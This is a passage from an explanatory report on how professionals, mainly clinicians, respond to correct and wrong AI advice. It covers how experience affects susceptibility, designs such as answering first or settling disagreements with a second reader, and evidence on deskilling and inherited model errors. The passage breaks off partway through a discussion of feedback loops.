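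Nobody read the mammograms without suggestions, so the table does not show accuracy before and after bad advice. The 80 per cent figures already include any help from correct advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* treats the comparison as strong because every reader received both correct and wrong suggestions. That rules out differences between readers as an explanation for the drop. But if the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions were harder to read, some of the drop would have happened without the bad advice.

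The missing comparison matters even more when judging seniority. A group's accuracy with wrong advice depends on three things:

accuracy with wrong advice = p × k + (1 − p) × c

Here p is the share of cases the group would get right alone, k is the share of those right answers it keeps after bad advice, and c is the share of its wrong answers it corrects despite that advice. Suppose juniors would get 30 per cent right alone and seniors 70 per cent, and both groups keep two-thirds of their right answers and correct none of their wrong ones. Juniors would then score 20 per cent and seniors 47 per cent, close to the real results, even though both groups were equally likely to abandon a right answer.

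The benefit of seniority also depends on how often the model is wrong. If the rates in the table held for all of the last 40 mammograms, inexperienced readers got about 62 per cent right and very experienced readers about 71 per cent, while a reader who copied every suggestion would have got 70 per cent right. If the model were wrong only one time in twenty, the same rates would give 77 per cent for inexperienced readers and 80 per cent for very experienced readers, and a reader who copied every suggestion would get 95 per cent right.

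### Ear infections and broken bones

Two later studies recorded people's answers before and after advice. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) showed 21 photographs of eardrums to 259 Swedish physicians and medical students, who classified each as normal or as one of two kinds of ear disease. The participants then saw the same images with suggestions from an invented AI, which was wrong about three of them. The researchers measured experience by years of clinical work, which may not have involved examining many ears.

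Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, compared 54 student radiographers with 40 qualified ones, whose experience ranged from a year or less to more than 20 years. Each participant looked for injuries or disease in arm or hand X-rays from up to three patients. The study used a real model that performed poorly, giving the right answer for only 12 of the 21 patients. Participants first saw a map of the areas that had influenced the model, then its answer. The table gives their accuracy before they saw either and after they had seen both.

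| Group | Cases with correct advice | Cases with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ears: medical students (73) | 69% to 83% | 35% to 17% |
| Ears: up to 5 years' work (78) | 64% to 81% | 40% to 24% |
| Ears: 6–10 years (74) | 67% to 83% | 42% to 27% |
| Ears: 11 years or more (34) | 71% to 87% | 56% to 36% |
| X-rays: students (54) | 44.3% to 57.3% | 59.0% to 49.4% |
| X-rays: qualified (40) | 50.5% to 65.2% | 68.6% to 64.3% |

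In one study, the most experienced physicians gained 16 percentage points from correct advice, about as much as everyone else. In the other, qualified radiographers gained slightly more than students.

The results for wrong advice are less consistent. Qualified radiographers lost less than half as many points as students. The most experienced physicians' accuracy fell by 20 points, more than any other group's, although Hedman and colleagues write that wrong suggestions did not mislead them. These physicians were still the most accurate group because their accuracy had been the highest to begin with.

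Someone who starts with more right answers has more to lose, so points lost are not the best measure here. Across all 259 participants, 41 per cent of first answers were right on the three images with wrong advice. After seeing the advice, people kept 46 per cent of those right answers and corrected 10 per cent of their wrong ones. At these rates, the students would have scored about 22 per cent and the most experienced physicians about 30, but they actually scored 17 and 36. Better first answers therefore account for about 8 of the 19 points between the two groups, and the remainder suggests that senior physicians were also more likely to keep a right answer.

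That second conclusion is weak because it rests on only three images. They were also unusually hard, since people had got 67 per cent of the others right without help. Some changes of answer may have had nothing to do with the advice, because participants abandoned 9 per cent of their right answers even when the AI agreed with them. The X-ray results are also uncertain, because only 92 final answers followed wrong advice, the difference in accuracy between students and qualified staff could be due to chance, and many participants viewed the images on their phones.

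### Completed training

In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 21 participants read the records of four children and decide whether to refer each one for an autism evaluation. For two of the children, software highlighted relevant behaviour and suggested a diagnosis. About half of the participants had completed their medical training, and the researchers counted them as experienced clinicians.

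When the software was wrong, trainees got none of four decisions right and trained clinicians got four of six right. When it was right, trainees got 11 of 16 right and trained clinicians got 9 of 16 right. This is the only one of these studies to suggest that senior staff benefit less from good advice as well as being harmed less by bad advice. The contrast was statistically significant, but one or two different decisions about wrong advice could have changed this result. In one of the two cases where the software was wrong, the researchers had also accidentally left in a sentence saying that the child had autism.

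Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, found a much larger difference between trainees at different stages. They tested ten radiology residents in their first three years and ten in their fourth or fifth, all of whom had completed a placement in breast imaging. The residents read 15 fictional reports with an AI estimate of cancer risk, and about half of the estimates were badly wrong. Early-stage residents recommended the right next step in 77 per cent of cases when the estimate was good and 45 per cent when it was bad. For advanced residents, the figures were 91 and 89 per cent.

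The estimates made almost no difference to the advanced residents, so good ones may not have helped them either. Nobody worked without an estimate, so the study could not test this. The residents also read descriptions of scans rather than the scans themselves, and a wrong estimate may be easier to spot when someone else has already found and described the lump.

### False alarms in brain scans

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) included an unaided reading, which the mammography experiment lacked. An aneurysm is a bulge in an artery that can burst. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms in 20 brain scans, once with commercial software and once without, at least four weeks apart. The software gave false alarms on ten of the scans. Three readers were residents with no more than a year in neuroradiology,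 three were qualified radiologists and three were qualified neuroradiologists.

The residents and the neuroradiologists assessed places where the software would raise a false alarm for an aneurysm. Without the software, each group was certain that there was no aneurysm in 19 of 30 assessments. With it, the neuroradiologists were still certain in 19, but the residents were certain in only 7. The residents also recommended follow-up MRI scans for 21 of the false alarms, up from 9.

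Yet the residents had the most to gain from the software. They found 69 per cent of the real aneurysms alone and all of them with its help, while the neuroradiologists went from 94 to 97 per cent. The neuroradiologists gained less because they had missed few aneurysms, not because they had rejected good advice. The difference in susceptibility to wrong advice is striking because both groups had judged the falsely flagged places similarly without help. However, it rests on three people at each level.

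### Experience and overall benefit

Researchers disagreed about who gains most from a model well before these experiments. *The Added Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Physicians’ Performance*, a review of chest imaging studies, found that less experienced doctors gained more in some studies and more experienced doctors gained more in others.

Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, using 140 of the radiologists from Agarwal and colleagues' chest X-ray experiment. They measured how much closer to or further from the specialists' opinion the model moved each radiologist's probabilities. The effect on individuals ranged from an improvement of 1.4 percentage points to a deterioration of 1.3 points.

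The researchers then tried to predict which radiologists would benefit, using whether they had more than six years' experience, specialised in the chest or had used AI tools before. These factors did not reliably predict benefit, alone or combined. When the researchers used all three, the radiologists they expected to benefit more improved by 0.07 points, and the others by 0.09. Each figure is uncertain by about 0.3 points, so the study could have missed a modest effect of experience.

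Yu and colleagues found that radiologists who were more accurate alone were also more accurate with the model, but did not reliably gain more or less from it. Weaker radiologists appeared to gain much more when the researchers measured skill and improvement on the same X-rays, because someone who misreads an X-ray through bad luck will probably do better the next time, even if the model contributes nothing. The pattern was no longer statistically significant when they measured skill on one set of X-rays and improvement on another.

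These findings do not rule out that seniority protects against wrong advice, because the comparison by experience averaged over all predictions, most of which were good. When the model's probability was within 20 points of the specialists', it improved radiologists' estimates by 0.7 points on average. In the rare cases where it was more than 80 points out, it made them 17 points worse. Senior radiologists could have handled those few predictions much better than junior ones without noticeably changing their average benefit.

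Participants in the analysis of experience had between 1 and 45 years of it (Rajpurkar, 2024, *Reporting Summary*), whereas several of the studies that found seniors less susceptible compared them with students or trainees. Most of the protection may therefore come from early training in the particular task, with later years adding little. The mammography experiment is some evidence against this, since readers with 11 years' experience did much better when given wrong advice than those with 13 months.

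### Skill, confidence and knowledge of the model

A senior professional may be better at the task, surer of their own judgement, or more familiar with the model's mistakes. The evidence is strongest for skill. Skilled people start with more right answers, so they would have more left after bad advice even if they were no better at resisting it. They may also be better at checking a suggestion. Half of the false alarms in the brain scans were loops in normal blood vessels, which a neuroradiologist can recognise without knowing anything about the software. The residents may have passed over those loops when working alone, but been unable to rule out an aneurysm once the software flagged the loops.

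The advanced breast-imaging residents also seem to have recognised the AI's bad estimates from the cases. Their typical confidence in an estimate was 5 out of 5 when it was right and 1 when it was wrong. For early-stage residents, it fell only from 4 to 3.

Skill may offer less protection when the model misses something, because a radiologist has to look at a tumour to recognise it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which ten readers from the British breast-screening service did a task similar to their usual work. They detected 71 per cent of a set of cancers without AI, but only 39 per cent when using a system that had failed to flag them.

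Greater confidence makes people less likely to follow any advice, good or bad. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, inexperienced readers typically rated their own ability at 2 out of 10 and the AI's accuracy at 9, so their deference is unsurprising. But if the very experienced readers had differed only in confidence, they would also have rejected more correct suggestions, and they were as accurate as the others when the suggestions were right. Qualified radiographers also changed their minds less often than students but gained just as much from correct advice. Both results suggest that the senior staff had better judgement as well as more confidence.

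Confidence can do harm without greater skill, as it seems to have done to the baseball enthusiasts who neglected a good rule. In the autism study, the trained clinicians were much more confident than the trainees (an average rating of 1.48 out of 2, compared with 0.92), but they were right in 64 per cent of cases, compared with 60. Their confidence could explain why they both resisted wrong suggestions and made less use of right ones.

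Knowing how a model fails might protect people best, but these studies barely test this. Yu and colleagues found that radiologists who had used AI tools before benefited no more than those who had not, but experience with one tool may teach them little about another's mistakes, and may even make them distrust such tools in general. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, the researchers recorded experience with such tools separately from experience with mammograms, because a senior radiologist had warned them that many colleagues had bad memories of older detection software.

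General teaching about AI doesn't cover a particular model's weaknesses. The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial accepted serious errors despite their training, although the trial had no untrained group to show whether the training had helped. Long service is also unlikely to teach staff a model's weaknesses where they rarely see results, and a radiologist with 30 years' experience knows no more than a trainee about the mistakes of a model the hospital installed last week. Researchers could test whether knowing these weaknesses helps by telling some senior and junior staff which cases a model tends to get wrong, and telling the others only its overall accuracy.

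## Whether the form, timing or division of work improves accuracy

A hospital with inexperienced staff and an imperfect model can still change how the staff use the model's output. It can ask staff for their own opinion before they see the output, slow them down, show them the model's confidence level, or show them the output on only some cases. It can also stop having a person and a model judge the same case together. Most of these changes take extra time, and some help when the person and the model are about equally accurate but reduce accuracy when one is much better.

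### Judging before looking

People who record an answer before seeing the model's have an independent opinion to compare with it. Koehler and Beauregard's students lacked one when they saw another person's estimate first. But answering first doubles the number of judgements people make, and they still don't know which answer to believe when the two differ.

Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2025), in *Five Degrees of Separation*, compared several arrangements in four medical settings. Fourteen radiologists looked for abnormalities in knee scans, 44 medical professionals and students classified heart tracings, 16 orthopaedists looked for spinal fractures in X-rays, and 256 specialists and trainees judged short endoscopy videos. The table shows how often the final answer was right.

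| | Knee scans | Heart tracings | Spine X-rays | Endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 76% | 54% | 79% | 77% |
| Model alone | 80% | 70% | 78% | 82% |
| Person sees the model's answer at once | 84% | 82% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Person answers first, then sees it | 77% | 66% | 88% | 80% |
| Second person settles disagreements | 87% | 63% | 89% | 85% |

In both settings that allowed the comparison, people did worse when they had to answer first. Radiologists who answered first on the knee scans gained only one point from the model. This may be because, in Campagner and colleagues' earlier figures for knee scans, the final reading was right only about half the time when the radiologist and the model disagreed.

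The result for heart tracings is suspiciously good. The researchers randomly divided the readers into two groups, but measured unaided accuracy only in the group that answered before seeing the model's answer. That group's first answers were right 54 per cent of the time and matched the model's 61 per cent of the time, so the reader, the model or both were right on at most about 82 per cent of tracings. The other group scored 82 per cent. If its members were no better at reading tracings alone, they must have chosen correctly almost every time they disagreed with the model. They were probably better readers, or else seeing the model's answer led them to notice things they would otherwise have missed.

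Other studies give less reason to think that the order matters much. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) compared doctors who used an AI during their reasoning with doctors who used it afterwards, and both groups became substantially more accurate. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which an AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first or second opinion, though doctors working with the AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone. A hospital has little reason to expect that having staff answer first will make decisions more accurate, but it may still want a record of what they would have decided without the model.

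### Delays and written reasons

Answering first is one form of cognitive forcing, which means designing software so that people have to think before accepting its output. Other forms make people wait for the output, ask for it, or write down a reason for their decision.

Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three of these designs in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), in which 199 people chose ingredients to replace in pictured meals. Some had to answer before seeing the model's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they clicked a button. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing people the suggestion and an explanation. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. Staff who dislike a system may find ways around it.

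Reducing over-reliance does not guarantee more right answers. In the earlier example of a hundred cases, the professional and the model disagreed on 25, of which the professional was right on 10 and the model on 15. Suppose a delay leads the professional to keep two more of their 10 right answers but also to reject three more of the model's 15 corrections. Over-reliance falls, but the professional ends up with one fewer right answer overall.

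The effect of requiring a written reason depends on which decisions need one. If staff must explain every override, following the model becomes the easier choice, as it did for the online workers in Beck and colleagues' study. If staff must explain every change to their own first answer, they will probably ignore more of the model's good advice. To avoid favouring either answer, an employer could require a reason whenever the person and the model disagree, whichever answer the person chooses. Even then, staff may treat the reason as a formality, as Kentucky's bail judges could.

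### Showing how sure the model is

A confidence figure lets people give the model more weight in some cases than in others. Showing one helped in Behzad and colleagues' experiment but made no significant difference on average in Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study gained nothing overall from seeing the model's full probabilities.

The figure also has to match how often the model is right, and one that is well calibrated in one place can be badly wrong in another. Suppose a company tests its software on X-rays, half of which show a collapsed lung, and finds that 80 per cent of those with a particular score show one. The score multiplies the odds of a collapsed lung by four, from 1:1 to 4:1. In an emergency department where one patient in 50 has a collapsed lung, the same score raises the odds from 1:49 to 4:49, a probability of about 8 per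 cent, so a doctor who reads the score as 80 per cent will greatly overestimate the risk.

A hospital can add a number to the screen for almost nothing, but making sure the number is right for its own patients costs more because the hospital needs to know the actual diagnoses of a good sample of them.

### The model as a second reader

A model can also check a case after a person has read it unaided and point out what they may have missed. The output then matters mainly when it differs from the person's reading.

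*Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca, 2026) tested this with 231 emergency department physicians in Türkiye. Pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, can be hard to see on an X-ray. Each physician looked at 20 chest X-rays, of which five showed an obvious pneumothorax, five a subtle one and ten none, as confirmed by CT scans. For each X-ray, the physicians said whether they saw a pneumothorax, or were unsure and would order a CT scan. They then saw the same image with the software's markings and said whether they would order a CT scan.

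The researchers report that physicians caught 54.8 per cent of subtle cases before seeing the markings and 85.0 per cent afterwards. They counted a case as caught if the physician had either seen the pneumothorax at first or decided on a CT scan after seeing the markings, so the rate could not fall.

It also overstates the software's contribution. The increase came from 349 of the 1,155 readings of subtle cases. In 138 of these, the physician was unsure at first and already wanted a CT scan. In the other 211, the physician had seen no pneumothorax and wanted a scan only after the alert. Those 211 readings account for 18 percentage points of the increase, which is still a large benefit, since many of these patients might otherwise have gone home with a collapsed lung.

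The researchers had expected the software to reduce the number of CT scans. Instead, physicians wanted a scan after 26.7 per cent of readings, up from 8.1 per cent. The increase was 31.6 percentage points for patients with a pneumothorax and 5.7 points for those without one. Half the X-rays in the study showed the condition, so most of the extra scans were for patients who had it. If only 20 of every 1,000 patients had it, the same increases would mean about six extra scans for patients with a pneumothorax and 56 for patients without one.

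These figures are uncertain because 30.2 per cent of the paired answers contradicted each other. The second question had no option for a physician whom the software had persuaded to order a scan, which may explain some of the contradictions. When the researchers excluded the contradictory answers, the overall increase shrank to about five points, and the increase for patients without a pneumothorax almost disappeared.

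A more serious limitation is that every marking was correct. The study therefore shows how much a second reader can add when it makes no mistakes, but not how many physicians would have dropped a correct diagnosis because the software marked nothing, or how many scans physicians would have ordered because of false alarms.

### Letting another person settle disagreements

A person and a model could each assess every case separately. If their answers match, that answer stands. If not, a second person judges the case without seeing either answer, so nobody has to decide how far to trust the model.

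Suppose each person is right with probability h and the model with probability m, and that all their errors are independent. On yes-or-no questions:

accuracy = hm + (1 − h)mh + h(1 − m)h

The first term is the chance that the first person and the model are both right. The second is the chance that only the model is right and the second person agrees with it, and the third is the chance that only the first person is right and the second person agrees with them. For the knee scans, where people were right 76 per cent of the time and the model 80 per cent, the formula gives 61 + 15 + 12 = 87 per cent after rounding, which is what Cabitza and colleagues found. For the heart tracings it gives 64 per cent, close to the actual 63 and below the model's 70. People were right on 54 per cent of the tracings, so a second person settled disagreements little better than chance.

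Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, compared this arrangement with ordinary advice in ten data sets containing more than 41,000 human decisions on subjects including skin cancer, fake videos and rearrest. Letting a second person settle disagreements was more accurate in all ten data sets, by 4.45 percentage points overall.

A second person settled disagreements with the model more accurately because the people who had answered first were reluctant to change their minds. In every 100 cases, the model disagreed with the first person and was right in about 21, and disagreed and was wrong in about 13. People who saw the model's advice after answering accepted it in only 34 per cent of the cases where it was right and rejected it in 80 per cent of those where it was wrong, so they settled 17 or 18 of the 34 disagreements correctly. A second person accepted the model's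 answer in 71 per cent of the cases where it was right but rejected it in only 47 per cent of those where it was wrong, which settles about 21 correctly.

The arrangement therefore does about 12 points worse than ordinary advice when the model is wrong. It did better overall because the models were right 77 per cent of the time. These results support the view that people override models too readily, at least among the mostly untrained participants in the ten data sets.

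Both research teams simulated the arrangement by combining answers that people had already given. A real second reader would know that the case was disputed and might judge it differently. The arrangement also used more labour than ordinary advice, since it needed a second person in 22 to 49 per cent of cases, depending on the data set. Nobody tested ordinary advice with the same extra help. People gained a lot when the second person was among the most accurate, but did slightly worse than with ordinary advice when that person was among the least accurate. A hospital could reserve its senior doctors for disagreements, which would take less of their time than reading every case.

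### Withholding the output

Software can also withhold its output in cases where it is likely to mislead, leaving people to rely on their own judgement. In Agarwal and colleagues' study, radiologists became more accurate when the model gave very low probabilities and less accurate when it gave intermediate ones, so hiding the intermediate ones might have avoided the losses and kept the gains.

However, radiologists who learned that the software withheld its output only when its confidence was low would treat a missing result as information, and could misinterpret it. They might also confuse a withheld result with a negative one. The British breast-screening readers who missed cancers that their software had not flagged seem to have relied too much on the absence of a flag. A hospital that withholds output would need to label withheld results differently from negative ones.

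Withholding a model's uncertain outputs also removes some good advice. If the model is right on 60 of 100 uncertain cases and a person alone is right on 55, hiding its outputs helps only if the person would have got fewer than 55 right after seeing them. Agarwal and colleagues' experiment had no group that saw only the more certain outputs, so the benefit of withholding the rest remains a prediction.

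### Separate jobs for people and models

Pranav Rajpurkar, who worked on the chest X-ray experiment with Agarwal, and the physician Eric Topol have argued for a larger change, in which radiologists and models no longer do the same task. In a 2025 editorial described in RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, they say that radiologists who work alongside a model do not know when to trust it and when to trust themselves.

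They propose three ways to divide the work. In the first, the AI prepares the case, for example by summarising the patient's records, and the radiologist interprets the images. In the second, the radiologist interprets the images and the AI then drafts the report and suggests follow-up. In the third, some cases go to the AI alone, some to a radiologist alone, and the rest to both. Radiology Today reports that Rajpurkar considers the third the most promising. A hospital could combine the three, perhaps letting the AI read chest X-rays first overnight and having doctors go first when they teach trainees.

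The case for separating the work of people and models is strongest where a person adds nothing to a model's accuracy. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) reanalysed 1,508 readings of possible melanomas and found that clinicians using an AI scored about eight points higher than clinicians alone, but about two points lower than the AI alone.

A model can still mislead people when the tasks are separated. A radiologist who relies on an AI's summary may never learn that it left out an earlier operation. Leaving the final report to the AI carries a similar risk, because the radiologist has to notice if the wording no longer matches what they saw. The editorial calls for testing these arrangements in pilot programmes that measure accuracy and what happens to patients.

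### Sending the confident cases to the model

Dividing cases works only if the hospital can tell which ones to give to the model. The obvious method is to give it the cases where its confidence is high. In an invented example, people and a model could each judge 1,000 cases. The model's stated confidence is 95 per cent on 600 of them and 65 per cent on the other 400. The table shows how many cases people would get right, and how many the model would get right in two versions that are equally accurate overall.

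| Model's reported confidence | Cases | People right | Well-calibrated model right | Poorly calibrated model right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 540 | 570 | 498 |
| 65% | 400 | 300 | 260 | 332 |
| Total | 1,000 | 840 | 830 | 830 |

If the well-calibrated model takes the 600 confident cases and people take the rest, they get 570 + 300 = 870 right. That is more than either would get right alone, and people have to read only 400 cases. The poorly calibrated model is right on 83 per cent of cases whether it reports high or low confidence. Dividing the work in the same way then gives 498 + 300 = 798 right, which is fewer than either the model or people would get right alone.

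The model's calibration does not have to be perfect. Dividing the work this way is more accurate than using people alone as long as the model gets more than 540 of the 600 confident cases right, so a model that reported 95 per cent confidence but was right 92 per cent of the time would still help. But the hospital needs to know how accurate both the model and its own staff are on those cases. Once nobody reads them, the hospital may also stop finding the model's mistakes.

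Cases that a model calls normal seem suitable to leave to the model. In the hospital system that introduced software to detect blood clots in the lungs, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found that radiologists agreed with 97 per cent of the software's negative results. This does not show that the software was right, since both could have missed the same clots. It is also hard to tell who was right when radiologists found a clot that the software had not. In 54 per cent of these patients' follow-up scans within 30 days, the radiologist and the software agreed that there was no clot. The radiologist may have been wrong the first time, or treatment may have removed the clot in the meantime.

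### When the model is much better alone

Most of these arrangements assume that people and the model perform about equally well. In a study Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026, the model did much better. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, coordinates several AI agents that question a simulated patient, order tests and discuss the diagnosis. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83.2 per cent of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36.1 per cent for generalist physicians who could consult reference materials. On 325 emergency cases, the figures were 80.3 and 46.8 per cent. The tests the system chose would also have cost between a third and a half as much as the physicians' tests.

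UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* reports that the physicians worked alone and that the comparison left out the specialists and medical teams who usually handle such difficult cases. Including them would probably have narrowed the gap. But the AI's advantage did not depend on Microsoft's elaborate system, because the language model GPT-5 reached 78.9 per cent on the hard cases with only a short prompt.

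When a model is this much more accurate than a person, giving the person the final say can greatly reduce accuracy. Suppose a physician is right on 36 of 100 cases, a model is right on 83, and their errors are independent. Both would be right on about 30 cases, only the model on 53, only the physician on six, and neither on 11. A physician who always recognised the right answer when either had it would get 89 cases right, only six more than the model alone. If the physician accepted 34 per cent of the model's corrections and rejected 80 per cent of its mistaken advice, as people did in Berger and colleagues' ten data sets, the physician would get about 53 right.

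Physicians who knew the model's record might defer to it much more than that. Asking a second physician to settle disagreements would not help, because the second would usually be wrong too. It would be sensible to leave diagnosis to the model in nearly all such cases and give people the work that it cannot do or the study did not test. Someone still has to notice that a patient is confused, examine them, and find out which risks they are willing to take. Meehl's distinction between gathering information and combining it applies here, although the system also did part of the gathering by choosing questions and tests.

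A common reply is that real cases, unlike simulated ones, often have no known answer. Researchers can include a case in such a study only if someone has already settled what was wrong with the patient. Many patients recover before anyone finds out, or have several problems at once, and a model's score on settled cases may not apply to them. The emergency cases were more ordinary than those from the journal, but doctors had admitted all of those patients to hospital, so the cases exclude everyone they sent home, including anyone they sent home by mistake.

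This is a good reason not to assume the model would be right 83 per cent of the time in practice, but it is not evidence that doctors would do better. Nobody knows how accurate doctors are on unsettled cases either, and they have had little chance to learn from such cases. The reply is strongest outside medicine. A child protection agency could not set up Microsoft's comparison for the families it leaves alone, because it has no list of right answers for them.

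Microsoft plans to test the system at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where consenting patients will use it alongside their normal care. Researchers will compare its recommendations with the doctors' decisions. If the system and the doctors disagree and the patient gets better, the researchers may be unable to tell which diagnosis was right.

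## What repeated use does to professionals and to later models

Most experiments on combining people and models last an hour or two, but a hospital that adopts a model may use it for years. In that time, its staff may learn from the model, lose skills they no longer practise, or pick up the model's mistakes. Their decisions may also become training data for the next model.

Some gains hold up in routine use. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a Swedish trial of breast screening with about 106,000 women. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual reading by two radiologists, and had 44 per cent less reading to do. Cancers found between screening rounds were no more common in the AI group. But the trial did not test how well the radiologists could still read mammograms without the AI, which they may need to do when it breaks down or makes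 a mistake.

### Colonoscopy without the software

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. AI software can help by marking suspicious growths on the live video.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 very experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The centres introduced AI software in late 2021 and switched it on or off according to the date. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations in the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4 per cent of the 648 they did with it off in the three months afterwards. Differences in the patients' age and sex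 do not explain this fall of six percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*, published in June 2026, presents this as a sign of how quickly AI can erode ability. Budzyń and colleagues are more cautious, because they only compared two periods and other things changed between them. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres had room for more people from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have hurried, but the study has no record of how long the doctors spent inspecting each bowel. Chance may also have contributed, since the centre with the highest detection rate beforehand, 39.7 per cent, had the largest fall.

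The examinations with the software on give another reason for doubt. In randomised trials, such software raised the detection rate by about eight percentage points on average. If the patients had been similar in both periods and the doctors had become worse only at working alone, the rate with the software on should have been well above 28.4 per cent, but it was 25.3 per cent. Either the later patients had fewer adenomas to find, or the software helped these doctors very little, or the doctors had become less attentive even when it was on.

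Budzyń and colleagues point out that a real loss of skill would also change how earlier trials should be interpreted. If using AI on some days makes doctors less careful on days without it, a trial that compares the two will exaggerate the benefit of AI.

### After the software has gone

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after their use of such software. The table shows how often the doctors found a growth at least 5 millimetres across.

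| Doctors | Before | With AI | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors did better with the software, but the gain does not seem to have lasted. Three of the seven, whose detection rates had been the lowest from the start, did 25 or fewer examinations in the final period, which pushed up the group's average. After the researchers adjusted for differences between doctors, almost none of the improvement remained.

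Experienced doctors did not clearly lose skill either, but the study is too small to rule out a loss. A fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the Polish one, is within its margin of error. The study also excluded growths under 5 millimetres, which are probably the easiest to miss.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so the harm may fade once doctors stop using the software. That would fit a lapse in attention better than a loss of ability. A doctor who is used to waiting for the software to mark a growth may search less actively when it is off, and recover the habit later.

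Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI did not decline after the software arrived, but doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could hide some harm. *Augmentation or erosion?* rates the evidence for lost skill as only a signal from a single study, and the Norwegian results give no reason to rate it higher.

### Skills that people never learn

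Beginners face a different risk, because a model may do the work they would have learned from. Bauer, Nofer and colleagues (2022), in *The Effects of Discontinuing Machine Learning Decision Support*, gave people a series of unfamiliar logic puzzles. Some had a model's predictions for the first half and then lost them without warning. They learned less about solving the puzzles than people who had worked alone throughout, even though the researchers gave participants feedback the whole time. Those who had trusted the model blindly suffered most.

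Scientific American describes a similar result from a randomised trial by the AI company Anthropic. Fifty-two software engineers did a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant, and then took a quiz on what they had learned. Those with the assistant averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. The gap was especially large on questions about finding errors in code, the skill engineers need to check an AI's work. The trial covered only one task, so it cannot show what happens over a career. The same article mentions accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade. When their employer removed it, they had forgotten how to do several routine jobs.

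Employers may need these skills to repair the model. Bauer and colleagues note that a model can stop working when the world changes and its training data no longer apply. Skilled people then have to decide cases unaided until there are enough new data to retrain it.

### Mistakes that outlast the model

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested whether people keep making a model's mistakes after they stop receiving its advice. The participants, students and online volunteers, classified pictures of invented tissue samples made up of dark and light cells. Half had to call a sample positive if most of its cells were dark and negative if most were light, and the other half used the reverse rule. A simulated AI gave correct advice on every kind of sample except those with 40 per cent dark cells and 60 per cent light, for which its advice was always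 wrong.

The table shows how often people misjudged those samples in the second and third experiments, which had about 200 participants each.

| Group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2: AI, then no AI | 35% | 18% |
| Experiment 2: no AI in either phase | 6% | 5% |
| Experiment 3: AI, then no AI | 37% | 33% |
| Experiment 3: no AI, then AI | 7% | 37% |

In both experiments, people who had used the AI kept making its mistake when they worked without it. Practising alone first did not protect people from following bad advice later. In the third experiment, 81 per cent of people said they had noticed that the AI made mistakes, but noticing did not protect people either.

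People seem to have learned a new rule from the AI, rather than having stopped looking carefully and needing time to start again. The evidence comes from samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had no right answer and which the AI had never judged. In the third experiment, people who had started with the AI classified 74 per cent of these samples in the direction of its mistake, compared with 53 per cent among people who had not yet used it.

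The second phase came straight after the first, so the experiments do not show whether the mistake would last for weeks. The participants also had no professional habits to rely on. But they knew the correct rule and could see the cells, whereas a professional who picks up a model's mistake may have no such rule to check it against.

Warnings seem to help a little. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), some students learned beforehand that 20 per cent of the AI's recommendations were wrong. While using it, they misjudged 13 per cent of the critical samples, while students who had no information about its accuracy misjudged 29 per cent. Once the AI was off, the rates were 7 and 19 per cent, but this difference could be due to chance. In a second experiment, a general warning about errors and bias reduced inherited mistakes. In a third, people who were warned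 and used the AI still made more errors than people who worked without it.

People can also pass a bias to a model and get it back stronger. In experiments that Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot published in 2024, people had a slight tendency to judge groups of faces as sad. A model trained on their answers exaggerated this tendency, and people who then worked with the model became more biased over time.

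### When decisions become the next model's answers

Many organisations do not know the right answers to past cases, so they train models on what their staff decided. Once the staff use a model, this creates a loop:

1. The model's output moves the professional's decision towards it.
2. The organisation records the decision as the correct answer.
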